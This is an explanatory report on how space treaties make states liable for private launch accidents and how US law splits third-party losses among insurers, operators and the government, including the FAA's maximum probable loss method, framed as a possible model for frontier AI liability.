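# How national space laws pass state liability to private operators, and whether the model suits frontier AI

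## Why does a state pay for damage done by a private space company?

Space law consists of the treaties and national statutes that govern rockets, satellites and their operators. Governments wrote the main treaties in the 1960s and 1970s, when they did nearly all the launching themselves, and they agreed that states would be liable for damage that space objects cause in other countries. Companies now do much of the launching. *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the United States Congress, cites one count of 154 launches by American commercial providers in 2024, nearly 60% of the world's total. The old liability rules still apply, so if a company's rocket falls on a foreign town, the foreign government can claim compensation from the government of the country that the rocket was launched from.

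Several governments have passed laws that make the company pay part of this cost. The United States, France and the United Kingdom each license the *operator* (the private company that launches, controls or brings back a space object), require it to carry insurance, make it bear some of the loss, and promise public money for losses above a set amount. A similar arrangement might be useful for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because states may one day be liable to other countries for harm caused by developers on their territory.

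### What the treaties require

The founding text is the 1967 *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, known as the Outer Space Treaty. Article VI makes states bear "international responsibility" for national activities in space, whether a public agency or a private body carries them out. It also requires the "appropriate" state to authorise private activities and keep supervising them. A state that launches an object, procures the launch, or lends its territory or facility for it is a *launching state*. Article VII makes that state liable to pay for damage the object does to another state party or to that state's people or companies.

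Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty began as a Cold War compromise. According to *The Origins of Authorisation* (von der Dunk, 2011), the Soviet Union wanted no private business in space, while the United States refused to rule it out in law, though it did not expect private spaceflight soon either. The Soviet Union gave way on condition that some state would always be responsible for whoever flew, an arrangement von der Dunk summarises as "private activity but public responsibility". The UN General Assembly adopted the formula in 1963, and the treaty copied it almost word for word.

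Under ordinary international law, a state is directly responsible for its own acts, but for a private person's acts only if the state itself failed to take due care. Von der Dunk points out that Article VI removes this distinction. A government that wrote sensible rules, inspected the rocket and refused every doubtful application would still be responsible for what the company did in space.

The 1967 text is thin on the terms of payment. Article VII has no explicit requirement of fault, and the entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages* calls its relationship to Article VI unclear. States supplied the detail five years later in the *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Object* (1972), or Liability Convention, which has two rules:

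- For damage on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight, the launching state is "absolutely liable" (Article II). The claimant has to show that the space object caused the damage and need not prove that anyone made a mistake.
- For damage elsewhere to another state's space object, or to people or property on board, the launching state pays only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault (Article III).

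The usual justification for the stricter rule is the high risk inherent in space activities, as Gabriele Redigonda explains in *Space Liability*, a collection by Bratu, Makapela and colleagues. He adds that there is no settled way to measure fault in orbit, so a state whose satellite is damaged in a collision has to prove fault without a definition in the Convention. Liability for damage on the ground is not quite absolute, because a launching state escapes liability to the extent that it can prove gross negligence or intent on the claimant's side. Perry (2025), in *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before*, considers this defence quite difficult to establish.

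One launch can have several launching states. In Perry's example, Germany and France build a satellite and launch it from Kazakhstan, which makes all three launching states. The victim's government may demand the whole sum from any of them, even Kazakhstan, which only provided the launch site. The state that pays can then claim contributions from the others.

Article XII of the Liability Convention requires a launching state to pay whatever restores the victim to the condition "which would have existed if the damage had not occurred", with no ceiling. Stephan Hobe, in Bratu and colleagues' collection, calls the liability "in principle unlimited". But the Convention covers only death, injury, harm to health and damage to property, which Perry reads as excluding purely economic loss. There is also no court that can collect the money. Governments negotiate through diplomatic channels, and if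 a year of talks fails, either side can call for a three-member Claims Commission, whose award is binding only if both have agreed to that. A launching state that resisted a claim would therefore have considerable room to bargain.

By Perry's count, states had brought one formal claim under the Convention by the end of 2025. Canada brought it after the Soviet nuclear-powered satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over Canadian territory in January 1978. Canada claimed $6,041,174.70 of the roughly $14 million it had spent finding and clearing radioactive debris, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981, according to documents in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), published by the Japanese space agency, JAXA. Schwartz and Berlin (1982) note in *After the Fall* that the settlement did not expressly acknowledge legal liability. The satellite belonged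 to the Soviet state, so there was no private operator to recover the money from.

### Why states legislate

Companies take no part in the Convention's claims procedure. If a spacecraft belonging to a company in one state wrecks the property of a company in another, the second state claims against the first. Perry accepts that this suits victims, since no company can pay as much as a government can. But he objects that whoever caused the harm does not pay, which is unfair and removes a reason to take care, and that a state may pay for an object it no longer controls.

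A government with private launch companies on its soil therefore has two reasons to pass a statute. First, it is answerable for what the companies do and has a treaty duty to authorise and supervise them, so it needs the legal power to refuse a launch, attach conditions to it or stop it. Dempsey (2016), in *National Laws Governing Commercial Space Activities*, describes the common method, in which the state authorises companies by licensing them and then supervises them through regulatory oversight. Second, if the government has to pay another state for a company's accident, it will want some of that money back, and without a statute or a contract it may have no clear right to it. Dempsey lists both reasons among the motives for national space laws, along with protecting the public and encouraging the industry.

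The legislative record supports his view, at least in part. According to the Congressional Research Service, treaty responsibilities were one motive for the 1988 US law on insurance and shared liability. The French space agency, CNES, explains in *Legislative and regulatory framework* that France adopted its Space Operations Act in 2008 to comply with the treaties.

Article VI makes authorisation compulsory but leaves its form to each state. Each state also decides whether and how to recover money from the operator. The Liability Convention regulates how joint launching states share the cost of compensation among themselves, but not whether any of them may pass its share to a company. The UN General Assembly's non-binding *Recommendations on national legislation relevant to the peaceful exploration* (2013) also treat authorisation more firmly than recovery. Space activities "should" require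 authorisation, but states "could consider ways of seeking recourse" from operators, and "could" introduce insurance requirements.

It is unsettled which activities a state must license, because the drafters never defined "national activities". Von der Dunk finds three readings among scholars: the activities of a state's nationals, the activities for which it is the launching state, or the activities under its jurisdiction. He finds no clear answer in state practice, since legislatures chose their own scope, probably without much thought. The difference shows when a satellite is sold to a foreign company in orbit. The buyer's state becomes responsible for the satellite's activities under Article VI, but it is not liable under Article VII if it had no part in the launch. The original launching state stays liable, even though the foreign company now controls the satellite. Perry reports that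 Austria and Denmark therefore require permission for such transfers, and that Denmark can make the new owner promise to cover the state's liability.

### Two promises with one name

Such a promise to bear a loss that would otherwise fall on someone else is an indemnity. National space laws contain two, one from the operator to the state and one from the state to the operator, and both are often just called "indemnity".

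Under the *operator indemnity*, the company must reimburse the government for claims that the government has to meet. When the government has already paid, lawyers call its claim against the company *recourse*. Perry gives eight examples of countries whose law provides for such a claim. Six are European, and the other two are South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

Under the *state guarantee*, the government promises the company, or in effect the people the company has harmed, that it will pay third-party losses above the insured or capped amount. A *third party* is a person or state that has no part in the space activity but suffers damage from it, such as a farmer under the flight path or the owner of an unrelated satellite. American sources usually call the guarantee "indemnification", but a British reader may take that word to mean the company's promise to the government. The UN General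 Assembly's phrase "indemnification procedures" could mean either promise.

A state can make both promises in one licence. The *operator cap*, the most an operator must pay or reimburse for one accident or licensed activity, sets where one promise ends and the other begins. The operator owes the state up to the cap and nothing beyond it. For damage above the cap, the state either pays under its guarantee or has nobody to recover from. If a statute gives the state recourse but sets no cap, the operator's liability is unlimited in law, though in practice a company can repay only what it has.

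A government that wants its money back from operators may still agree to a cap or a guarantee, mostly because it also wants a space industry. The proposal *International Liability for Damage* mentions government underwriting above a fixed sum as one way to limit companies' exposure and so encourage commercial activity. Lulu Makapela, writing in Bratu and colleagues' collection, describes the same tension in poorer countries. Their governments need operators to insure so that the state does not run up debts on a company's behalf, but the cost of insurance can keep new companies out. She suggests that states share the risk and, where they can, offer financial guarantees.

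### How a loss is divided

Insurance, the operator cap and the state guarantee together divide a loss into layers. The operator's insurer pays first, up to the sum insured. If the operator cap is higher than that sum, the operator pays the difference from its own funds. The state guarantee then covers losses above the cap, sometimes only up to a limit. None of these layers covers losses beyond that limit.

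The insurer pays for a loss up to the insured amount, the operator pays any further loss up to its liability cap, and the state pays any loss above the cap up to the limit of its guarantee. The scheme assigns no one to pay for losses beyond that limit. For example, if the insurance covers 100 million, the cap is 150 million and the guarantee ends at 1,000 million (all invented figures), the insurer pays the first 100 million of a loss, the operator pays the next 50 million and the state pays the next 850 million.

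| Third-party loss (millions) | Insurer | Operator's own funds | State guarantee | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 100 | 50 | 250 | 0 |
| 1,200 | 100 | 50 | 850 | 200 |

Few statutes match this exactly. Perry notes that many countries set the cap at the level of the compulsory insurance. This removes the second layer, so the operator pays only its premium as long as the insurer pays the claim. If the guarantee has no upper limit, there is no leftover loss. Some states provide for recourse but no guarantee. The United Nations' *Schematic overview of national regulatory frameworks for space activities* (2025) sets out the national variants in 106 pages.

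The layers describe who finally bears the loss, which can differ from who pays first. If a foreign victim's government claims against the launching state under the Liability Convention, that state pays and then seeks reimbursement from the operator and its insurer. The victim can instead sue the operator in the launching state's courts, which Article XI of the Convention expressly allows. The insurer then pays first, and the government pays only if the judgment reaches its layer. While that suit is pending, the victim's government cannot bring a Convention claim for the same damage.

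Who bears the remaining 200 million in the last row depends on the victims' nationality. If they are foreign and their government claims under the Convention, the launching state still owes the money. The Convention sets no ceiling on liability, and the limit on the state's guarantee to the company is set by national law, which cannot reduce what the state owes another state. If the victims are the launching state's own nationals, Article VII excludes them from the Convention. They can claim only under national law, and if that law also caps what they can recover from the operator, they bear the rest themselves.

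## How does United States law split the cost of a launch accident?

The United States began licensing private launches before it had a scheme for sharing the losses. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *SASC Tees Up Extension of FAA Learning Period and Third Party Indemnification*, President Reagan made the Department of Transportation responsible for commercial launches in 1983. In 1984, Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Act, which gave the department power to license launches and included a section on liability insurance. Congress replaced that section in November 1988 with a scheme that divides third-party losses between the operator and the government.

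The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which issues the licences on the department's behalf, explained the purposes of the 1988 amendments in a regulation, *Financial Responsibility Requirements for Licensed Launch Activities* (1998). Congress wanted to stop the companies involved in a launch from suing one another and to protect the industry from catastrophic claims by outsiders. The operator's insurance would also cover part of the government's own potential liability, including under the space treaties, at little or no public cost. *Commercial Space Launches* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, adds that Congress wanted to help American launch companies compete while keeping the cost to taxpayers low.

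The scheme is now in two sections of title 51 of the United States Code. Section 50914 covers insurance and waivers between the participants, and section 50915 covers the state guarantee. Both apply to launches and, since 1998, to reentries. GAO notes that they apply to American companies wherever they launch from, and to foreign companies that launch from the United States or return a spacecraft there.

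### The first tier: insurance

*§50914 Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, reproduced on the website PolicyRisk, requires every operator to buy liability insurance or otherwise show that it can pay. The amount must match the maximum probable loss (MPL), the largest loss that regulators treat as reasonably expected from the launch or reentry. The FAA sets one figure for third-party claims and another for damage to government property, such as a launch pad at a federal site. It first consults NASA and the Air Force, and has 90 days to set the figures after receiving the information it needs.

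Congress capped the insurance an operator must carry for one launch or reentry at $500 million for third-party claims and $100 million for damage to government property. If the world insurance market cannot supply that much at reasonable cost, the cap falls to the amount it can.

In practice the third-party requirement has usually been far below $500 million. GAO found that it averaged about $99 million across the licences active in January 2012, with a high of about $267 million. Operators had been paying about 1% of the insured amount for cover, so the average requirement would have cost around $1 million per launch.

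The ceilings are fixed in dollars, while the government's layer above them rises with inflation. If Congress had indexed the $500 million ceiling to consumer prices from January 1989, it would now be about $1.4 billion. Section 50914 requires the Secretary of Transportation to review the ceilings every year and propose adjustments, but the 2026 text still has the original $500 million and $100 million. The fixed ceiling matters only for a launch with an MPL above it, and no launch had one that high in 2012. For such a launch, the government would start paying at a lower amount, in real terms, than Congress chose in 1988.

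The launch operator buys one insurance policy, which must also cover its contractors and customers, the customers' contractors, and the government with its agencies, staff and contractors. In an example from the FAA, a rocket breaks up in flight and debris hits a nearby community. The residents sue both the launch company and the company whose satellite was on board. The launch company's policy covers both companies, up to its limit. The satellite company therefore needs no separate policy for the same risk, which leaves more of the insurance market's capacity for claims by outsiders.

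### Cross-waivers

In a *cross-waiver*, the participants in a launch agree to bear their own losses and not to sue one another. Section 50914 requires the operator, as a condition of its licence, to exchange cross-waivers with its contractors, subcontractors and customers, with the customers' contractors and, until September 2028, with passengers. The FAA can accept an equivalent arrangement. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2012 the FAA excused customers on SpaceX's flights to the International Space Station from signing, because it found the agreements already in place consistent with Congress's intent.

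If a launch company's contractor carelessly damages a customer's satellite, a waiver stops the customer from suing the contractor or the launch company. The customer must bear the loss itself or claim on its own property insurance. It keeps any rights it negotiated in the launch contract, such as a free second launch if the first one fails.

The government signs a waiver too, but gives up less than the companies do. It waives claims for damage to its property only above the amount of property insurance the operator had to buy. In the FAA's example, a rocket explodes just after lift-off and does $60 million of damage to a government launch pad. The FAA had required $40 million of property insurance, so the insurer pays $40 million and the government covers the other $20 million.

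A company can waive its own claims but not those of its employees. An engineer injured by another launch participant can claim workers' compensation from her employer or sue that participant. To cover such lawsuits, the waiver makes each company responsible for its own employees' losses. If the satellite owner's engineer wins damages from the launch company, the satellite owner has to reimburse the launch company.

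The government made no such promise for its own employees. Since 1989 the FAA had intended the operator's liability policy to cover claims by government employees and by employees of government contractors, and it had set the required amounts accordingly. Launch companies learned this only in the spring of 1997, when the agency put it in writing. That January, a Delta rocket had failed during a government launch at Cape Canaveral and damaged property there. The launch needed no FAA licence, but the accident led officials to look more closely at the insurance certificates that licensed companies were filing. According to the FAA, the discussions that followed exposed a "fundamental lack of understanding" among the companies.

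Some companies complained that the FAA's proposed rules moved risk from the government to them. The agency kept its position in the 1998 rule because a federal agency cannot take on a financial commitment of unknown size, with no money set aside for it, unless a statute authorises it. Promising to cover whatever government employees might win from other launch participants would have been such a commitment. Government employees therefore count as third parties, and the operator's insurer pays their claims. The same restriction explains much about the second tier.

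Cross-waivers also make the insurance cheaper. An accident is most likely to harm people and property at the launch site, and the waivers keep most of their claims out of the liability policy. The policy then mainly covers claims by government employees and by people uninvolved in the launch, who are less likely to be harmed.

### The second tier: the state guarantee

Under section 50915, the government is to pay successful third-party claims against the operator, its contractors, its customers or their contractors, to the extent that the total for one launch or reentry exceeds the required insurance. The payments can reach $1.5 billion above that amount, plus whatever is needed "to reflect inflation occurring after January 1, 1989" (current text reproduced by PolicyRisk, *§50915 Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*).

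The section names no price index. The usual measure is the consumer price index for all urban consumers, which stood at 121.1 in January 1989. It had reached 337.511 by October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The calculation is then:

$1.5 billion × 337.511 ÷ 121.1 ≈ $4.18 billion

The guarantee therefore covers up to about $4.2 billion today. GAO estimated it at about $2.7 billion in 2012 and $3.1 billion in 2017. It starts where the compulsory insurance ends, so for an operator required to carry $99 million of insurance, it would cover losses between $99 million and almost $4.3 billion.

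### The third tier: whoever is liable

The government does not promise to pay for losses above its layer. GAO describes this third tier as the launch company's responsibility. The company can buy extra insurance for it, but the law does not require any. More precisely, the loss falls on whoever is legally liable to the victims, which may include the customer. In the FAA's example of the debris and the nearby community, both companies "would remain liable for judgments against them" above the government's layer.

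| Tier | Third-party loss | Who pays | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Up to the MPL, at most $500 million | The operator's insurer | The operator must have cover to get a licence |
| Second | The next $4.2 billion or so | The United States government | Congress must provide the money |
| Third | Everything above that | Whoever is legally liable | The law requires no insurance |

United States law therefore has no operator cap. The two sections limit how much insurance an operator must buy and how much the government may contribute, but not what a victim can win in court. Congress had capped liability for nuclear accidents. *Liability Risk-Sharing Regime For U.S. Commercial Space Transportation* (2002), an FAA study, describes the original nuclear liability act of 1957, which combined $60 million of private insurance with $500 million of government money and limited all liability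 to the public to the total of $560 million. The launch law sets no such limit on victims' claims, although an operator facing several billion dollars of judgments might well go bankrupt before paying them.

### Exclusions and gaps in the insurance

Section 50915 bars the government from paying any part of a claim for harm that results from "willful misconduct by the licensee or transferee" (a transferee is a company that takes over a licence). Carelessness does not forfeit the government's guarantee, since neither the section nor the payment rule mentions negligence.

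The FAA's payment rule (eCFR, *§ 440.19 United States payment of excess third-party liability claims*) words the exclusion differently from the statute. It bars payment where the harm results from wilful misconduct "by the party seeking payment". The difference could matter if a launch company deliberately broke the safety rules and victims sued the owner of the satellite it was launching. Under the regulation, the innocent owner could still receive public money. Read literally, the statute would rule that out, because the launch company's misconduct caused the harm.

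In two situations the government pays from the first dollar of loss, rather than only after claims exceed the insurance. One is when the operator's policy excludes the claim. The FAA study notes, for example, that most commercial airline policies exclude war. Section 50915 lets the Secretary of Transportation pay third-party claims that fall within an exclusion "usual for the type of insurance involved". Under the eCFR text, an exclusion counts as usual only if insurance for the excluded risk is not commercially available at reasonable rates, and the operator must have certified the exclusion to the FAA. These conditions prevent an operator from lowering its premium by leaving out an insurable risk and then having the government cover the loss.

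The other situation arises because the FAA requires insurance only for a set period, and a space object can cause damage long after that period ends. For claims that section 50915 covers, the payment rule then has the government pay from the first dollar, up to the same inflation-adjusted limit. The section has no clause about expired policies, but the rule is a sensible reading of it, because once the FAA no longer requires insurance, there is no required amount for the claims to exceed.

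### What Congress would have to do

The government cannot simply write a cheque when claims exceed the insurance. Section 50915 makes payment depend on Congress, which must either have appropriated the money in advance or pass new legislation to fund a compensation plan. The procedure for a plan runs as follows:

1. When claims look likely to exceed the insurance, the Secretary of Transportation surveys the causes and extent of the damage and reports to Congress.
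2. Within 90 days of a court determination that liability may exceed the insurance, the President sends Congress a compensation plan. The plan sets out the total value of the claims, recommends where the money should come from and includes any legislation required.
3. If the plan needs new money or new legal authority, the Senate must consider it within 60 days of continuous session. A senator in favour can move to take the resolution away from a committee that has not reported it after 20 days. Debate on the resolution can last no more than ten hours, and nobody can amend it.

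The government must also have had notice of each claim it pays and a chance to help defend against it. The Secretary must approve any settlement that would use public money, and can refuse to pay an amount that seems unreasonable unless a court set it in a final decision.

The statute is inconsistent about the size of a compensation plan. The clause that sets the guarantee adjusts the $1.5 billion for inflation, but the clause on compensation plans limits a plan for a single event to $1.5 billion without mentioning inflation. Read literally, the statute lets the President propose only about a third of what the government may pay. The FAA assumes that a plan can include the inflation adjustment, and Congress probably meant this, since the adjustment would otherwise have very little effect. Congress could also remove the doubt when it votes on a plan, because a new statute can authorise any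 sum.

### Is it really a guarantee?

Laura Montgomery, a lawyer, argues that the United States does not indemnify launch companies, because to indemnify someone means to guarantee them against a loss. Congress has only offered to vote on whether to pay, and it might vote no. In *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”*, a post on the blog Ground Based Space Matters, she imagines a foreign company that launches from the United States with $100 million of insurance and causes more than $1 billion of damage. The executive branch would have to prepare a compensation plan, but Congress might not want to spend public money on a foreign company's accident.

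She is right on the legal point. Section 50915 requires payment only "to the extent" that Congress has provided for it, and the FAA observed in 1998 that the word "indemnification" does not appear in the statute. The fast procedure does not guarantee payment either. It can bring the plan to a vote in the Senate, but senators can still reject it, and section 50915 sets no similar timetable for the House of Representatives.

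Congress has made firmer promises to other companies. According to the FAA study, contractors that launched rockets for NASA had to buy as much insurance as the market would supply at reasonable cost, up to $500 million per launch. They could submit third-party claims above that to NASA, to a limit of $1.5 billion. NASA would pass the claims to the Treasury for payment from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for judgments against the United States. The sums resemble those in the launch law, but these payments needed no new vote in Congress, and a contractor whose claim the Treasury refused could take the dispute to a contract appeals board or a federal court. The 1998 rule gives another example, a law that lets certain agencies indemnify defence contractors against unusually hazardous or nuclear risks without regard to the usual limits on appropriations.

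Montgomery says she has never worked out why the industry likes the provision so much, but suggests that forcing the executive branch to ask for the money may be better than nothing. That seems plausible, because large claims would probably reach Congress after any serious accident, and section 50915 means they would come with a presidential request, a costed plan and a deadline in the Senate. Companies that GAO interviewed in 2012 believed that ending the provision could raise American launch prices.

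Congress has also extended the provision whenever it came up for renewal, but this is weak evidence that it would pay. Renewal costs nothing at the time, whereas a compensation plan could cost billions of dollars. The term "state guarantee" is therefore only partly accurate for the United States, because the executive must ask Congress for the money and Congress can refuse.

### Can the government recover a treaty payment?

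If a foreign victim's government claims under the Liability Convention, rather than the victim suing a company, the United States owes the compensation even if Congress refuses to fund it.

Neither section 50914 nor section 50915 gives the government recourse against the operator for such a payment. The only express duty to collect money is in section 50914(f), which requires agencies to collect what they are owed for damage to government property. Section 50914(e) comes closer to providing recourse, since it requires the Secretary to demand proof of financial responsibility "and other assurances" needed to protect the government from liability when a launch involves its facilities or personnel. That wording might support requiring an operator at a federal site to sign an indemnity, but it does not create a right to reimbursement. Perry gives eight examples of countries whose laws provide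 for recourse, and the United States is not among them.

Instead, the government relies on being an insured party. Section 50914 requires the operator's policy to protect the government to the extent of its "potential liability for involvement in launch services". According to the FAA, this protection includes liability that the treaties impose on the United States. For example, if Canada presented a valid claim for $80 million after a launch with $100 million of insurance, the operator's insurer would pay it, and the government would not need to recover the money from the operator.

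This protection has three limits. It covers only the insured amount, at most $500 million under the present ceiling, while the treaty liability has no ceiling. It ends when the policy does, but the treaty liability continues. And the government shares the policy with the operator, the customer and their contractors. Neither section gives the government priority for payment, so claims against the companies could use up cover that the government needed for a treaty claim.

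When claims exceed the insurance, who pays can depend on how foreign victims seek compensation. Suppose the excess is $500 million. If the victims sue the operator, it owes that amount and depends on Congress to approve a compensation plan. If their government claims under the Convention, the United States owes the $500 million, and the two sections give it no way to recover the money from the operator. Section 50915 would not apply, since it covers claims against the operator and other private participants and its timetable for a plan starts from a court determination. An operator might therefore prefer a treaty claim to a lawsuit, which is a strange result for a law partly intended to protect the government from treaty liability. Congress in 1988 was probably more worried about exposing companies to unlimited claims, as a right of recourse above the insurance would have done.

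### The expiry date

Congress has never made the guarantee permanent. Section 50915 applies only if the FAA receives a complete and valid licence application by a stated date, and the amendment notes in PolicyRisk's text list nine extensions of that date since 1999, some for only a year. Congress replaced the deadline of 31 December 2012 only in 2013, and the deadline of 31 December 2013 only in 2014, so new applications did not qualify for a short period each time.

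Congress last extended the guarantee in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 (Public Law 118-159), which changed the date in section 50915 from 30 September 2025 to 30 September 2028. SpacePolicyOnline describes the annual defence bill as one of the few that Congress has to pass, which makes it a convenient place to attach measures like this.

An operator that applies for a licence by the September 2028 deadline keeps the guarantee for launches under that licence after that date. This is more useful than it used to be, because the FAA's current licences can cover many launches of the same family of vehicles from several sites. Permits, a separate kind of authorisation, do not qualify.

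If Congress let the guarantee expire, the compulsory insurance and most of the cross-waivers would continue, because only the provisions for passengers expire with it. Operators with new licences would be liable for everything above their insurance, with no prospect of Congress voting to cover the excess.

PolicyRisk's text, last updated in April 2026, still gives the 2028 date. It does not yet incorporate Public Law 119-60, the defence act for the following fiscal year, so anyone relying on the date should check that act too.

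## How do regulators decide how much insurance to require?

In the United States, the amount depends on the maximum probable loss (MPL). If the FAA sets the figure too high, launch companies pay for cover they do not need, and if too low, taxpayers carry risk that Congress meant the companies to insure.

The MPL covers only losses that are "reasonably expected", and section 440.3 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* gives that phrase a numerical meaning through two thresholds:

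- A loss to third parties counts if its probability is at least one in ten million.
- A loss to government property, or to government personnel and workers at neighbouring launch operations, counts if its probability is at least one in 100,000.

According to a 2017 FAA report to Congress on its method, there should be only a one-in-ten-million chance that third-party claims from any launch exceed the maximum probable loss (MPL). The MPL therefore covers losses much less likely than the rule's phrase "reasonably expected" suggests. The threshold for government losses is looser because the government accepts more risk in supporting launches than the uninvolved public does. Accidents to government employees do not raise the amount of insurance required if their probability is below one in 100,000.

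### From a failing rocket to a dollar figure

The FAA calls its current procedure the risk profile method. It works as follows:

1. An analyst sets out the ways the rocket could fail at each moment of the flight and how it would behave afterwards, and gives each possibility a probability.
2. A computer simulates thousands of these accidents. For each one, it predicts where every fragment lands and whether anything explodes.
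3. The program compares the impacts with data on where people are and what buildings they are in, and counts the casualties. A casualty is a death or a serious injury. People in the open and people indoors have separate vulnerability models.
4. The program adds up the probabilities to give the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on.
5. The analyst finds the largest number of casualties whose probability still meets the threshold, and multiplies it by $3 million.
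6. The analyst allows for property damage, either by simulating it in a similar way or by adding a percentage of the casualty cost.

The fourth step distinguishes this calculation from an ordinary safety assessment, which looks at the average number of casualties per launch. The average doesn't show how bad the worst accidents might be. Suppose 100 people near a flight path each face a one-in-a-million chance of injury per launch, which gives an average of one casualty per 10,000 launches. If they are all in one building that a single piece of debris could destroy, there is a one-in-a-million chance of 100 casualties, and the MPL is $300 million before property damage. If they live so far apart that no accident could hurt more than one of them, the average is the same but the MPL is $3 million.

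The FAA normally sets separate insurance requirements for ground preparations and for flight, because the consequences of an accident can differ greatly between the two. Casualties are the main factor in both requirements. FAA staff estimated that casualties determine about 80% of third-party maximum probable losses (MPLs) for flight and close to 100% of those for the period before it, according to *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), the report of an industry committee that the FAA convened.

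For government property, the FAA counts the cost of replacing fixed facilities and equipment. It leaves out losses from interrupted work at the launch site. It also leaves out rockets, satellites and other movable property, because it assumes the government can keep them out of danger. If an accident damages them anyway, the FAA says the government can claim on the operator's property insurance. The committee objected that an insurer might refuse such a claim because the FAA hadn't counted that property when setting the amount of cover.

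### An invented launch

Suppose the simulations for a launch show only two kinds of accident that would hurt third parties. One has a probability of 2 in ten million and causes 50 casualties. The other has a probability of 5 in a hundred million and causes 300 casualties. Leaving out property damage keeps the sums simple.

The chance of at least 50 casualties is the sum of the two probabilities, or 2.5 in ten million, which meets the threshold of one in ten million. The chance of 300 casualties is 0.5 in ten million, which does not. The MPL is therefore 50 × $3 million, or $150 million. The larger accident would cost $900 million at the same rate, but it does not affect the insurance required, and would not even if it caused 3,000 casualties.

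The result depends heavily on two numbers that the FAA chose, the threshold and the cost of a casualty:

| Threshold | Cost per casualty | Casualties that count | MPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (current) | $3 million (current) | 50 | $150 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $10 million | 50 | $500 million |
| 1 in 100 million | $3 million | 300 | $900 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $3 million | 0 | $0 |

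At $10 million a casualty, the MPL reaches the $500 million statutory limit on compulsory insurance. With a stricter threshold of one in 100 million, the larger accident would count and raise the MPL to $900 million, but the operator would have to insure only the first $500 million. If the threshold were loosened to one in a million, neither accident would count and the operator would need no third-party insurance.

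The MPL can also be sensitive to the estimated probabilities. If the analyst had put the chance of the larger accident at 1 in ten million, twice the original estimate, the MPL would have been $900 million instead of $150 million. A real launch has many possible accidents of different sizes, so its MPL would usually change more gradually. But an analyst estimating such rare events could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

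### Three audits of the method

GAO has reviewed the calculation three times. At the first review, in 2012, the FAA was still using an older procedure called the "overlay method". The FAA estimated the area over which debris from one break-up would injure unsheltered people, rather than simulating many accidents. It multiplied this area by the population density and allowed for fires and collapsing buildings. It then valued each casualty at $3 million and added 50% for property damage.

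Insurers and disaster-modelling specialists told GAO that FAA's method was out of date. Insurers had long used catastrophe models, which simulate tens of thousands of events to estimate how likely each level of loss is. FAA officials replied that their method gave cautious results and that a more elaborate model might be no more accurate, because the probabilities would still be rough estimates. They said they had checked their figures against other methods, but they had not documented the checks, so GAO could not verify them.

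The outside experts disagreed about whether anyone could model launch accidents credibly. One expert thought researchers knew too little about what affects a launch, compared with what they knew about hurricanes. Another believed credible models were possible. A third suggested that nobody had built them because the government was covering the large losses, and that private insurers might build them if they had to bear those losses themselves.

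The FAA adopted simulation in April 2015 by its own account, or in April 2016 according to GAO. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017) reports that the FAA's contractors found the old casualty estimates were probably too high and rested on an unrealistic scenario. In 2012 one modeller had suspected that the FAA might be greatly underestimating casualties. The contractors' finding seems better founded, because they had examined the method in detail, while the modeller was reasoning from the general point that very rare accidents tend to be very large.

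The contractors also found that the 50% allowance for property was too high in some cases and too low in others. Debris falling on a residential area would cause little property damage compared with the losses from casualties, since houses are relatively cheap. Debris falling on an empty but expensive building, such as a neighbouring launch complex, could cause very costly damage without hurting anyone. The FAA cut the allowance to 25%, which reduces the total for an accident with 20 casualties from $90 million to $75 million. The lower percentage does not correct the underestimate for an empty launch complex, which needs a separate estimate.

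Both changes tended to reduce the insurance that operators had to buy. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) gives an average third-party MPL of about $51 million for five licences from 2016, with individual values from $10 million to $99 million. The average was $99 million in 2012, though some of the fall may reflect different rockets and launch sites.

The FAA's value for a casualty is probably too low, at $3 million, and has not changed since the agency issued its first licence in 1988. Juries at the time often awarded about $1 million for a death in a transport accident, and the agency chose a higher figure to be cautious. If the $3 million had risen with consumer prices since January 1989, it would now be about $8.4 million. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, which studied the question for the FAA, suggested roughly doubling the figure, although it could not get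 the data it wanted on accident payouts.

The FAA's casualty figure is hard to defend because it is based on jury awards from the 1980s, with no adjustment for inflation. GAO recommended in 2017 that the FAA update it. But it would be a mistake simply to substitute the figure the Department of Transportation uses to judge safety rules, which was $9.6 million per life in 2016. As the FAA points out, that figure measures what people would pay to reduce their risk of death, while the MPL is meant to estimate what victims could claim. A casualty may also be an injury, which could cost less than a death.

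In 2015, Congress required the FAA to evaluate its method and ensure that neither the government nor the companies carried more of the cost than intended. The FAA reported that its improved model achieved this. In a 2018 review, GAO disagreed because the FAA had not reconsidered the thresholds, which had stayed the same since the 1990s. A more accurate model can produce lower MPLs, and if the threshold does not change, more of the risk passes to the government without anyone deciding that it should.

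The FAA had not worked out how its new method would affect insurance premiums either. Officials said they had only a general idea of what companies paid, because the industry was reluctant to tell them. They blamed the gaps on limited resources and more urgent work. They also noted that new thresholds would require changing federal regulations.

### What the industry asked for in 2024

The committee that reported in March 2024 included launch companies such as SpaceX, Blue Origin and Rocket Lab, along with insurers, brokers, spaceports and academics. Of its 29 voting members, 26 accepted the report as written, one attached editorial comments, one recorded an exception and one abstained.

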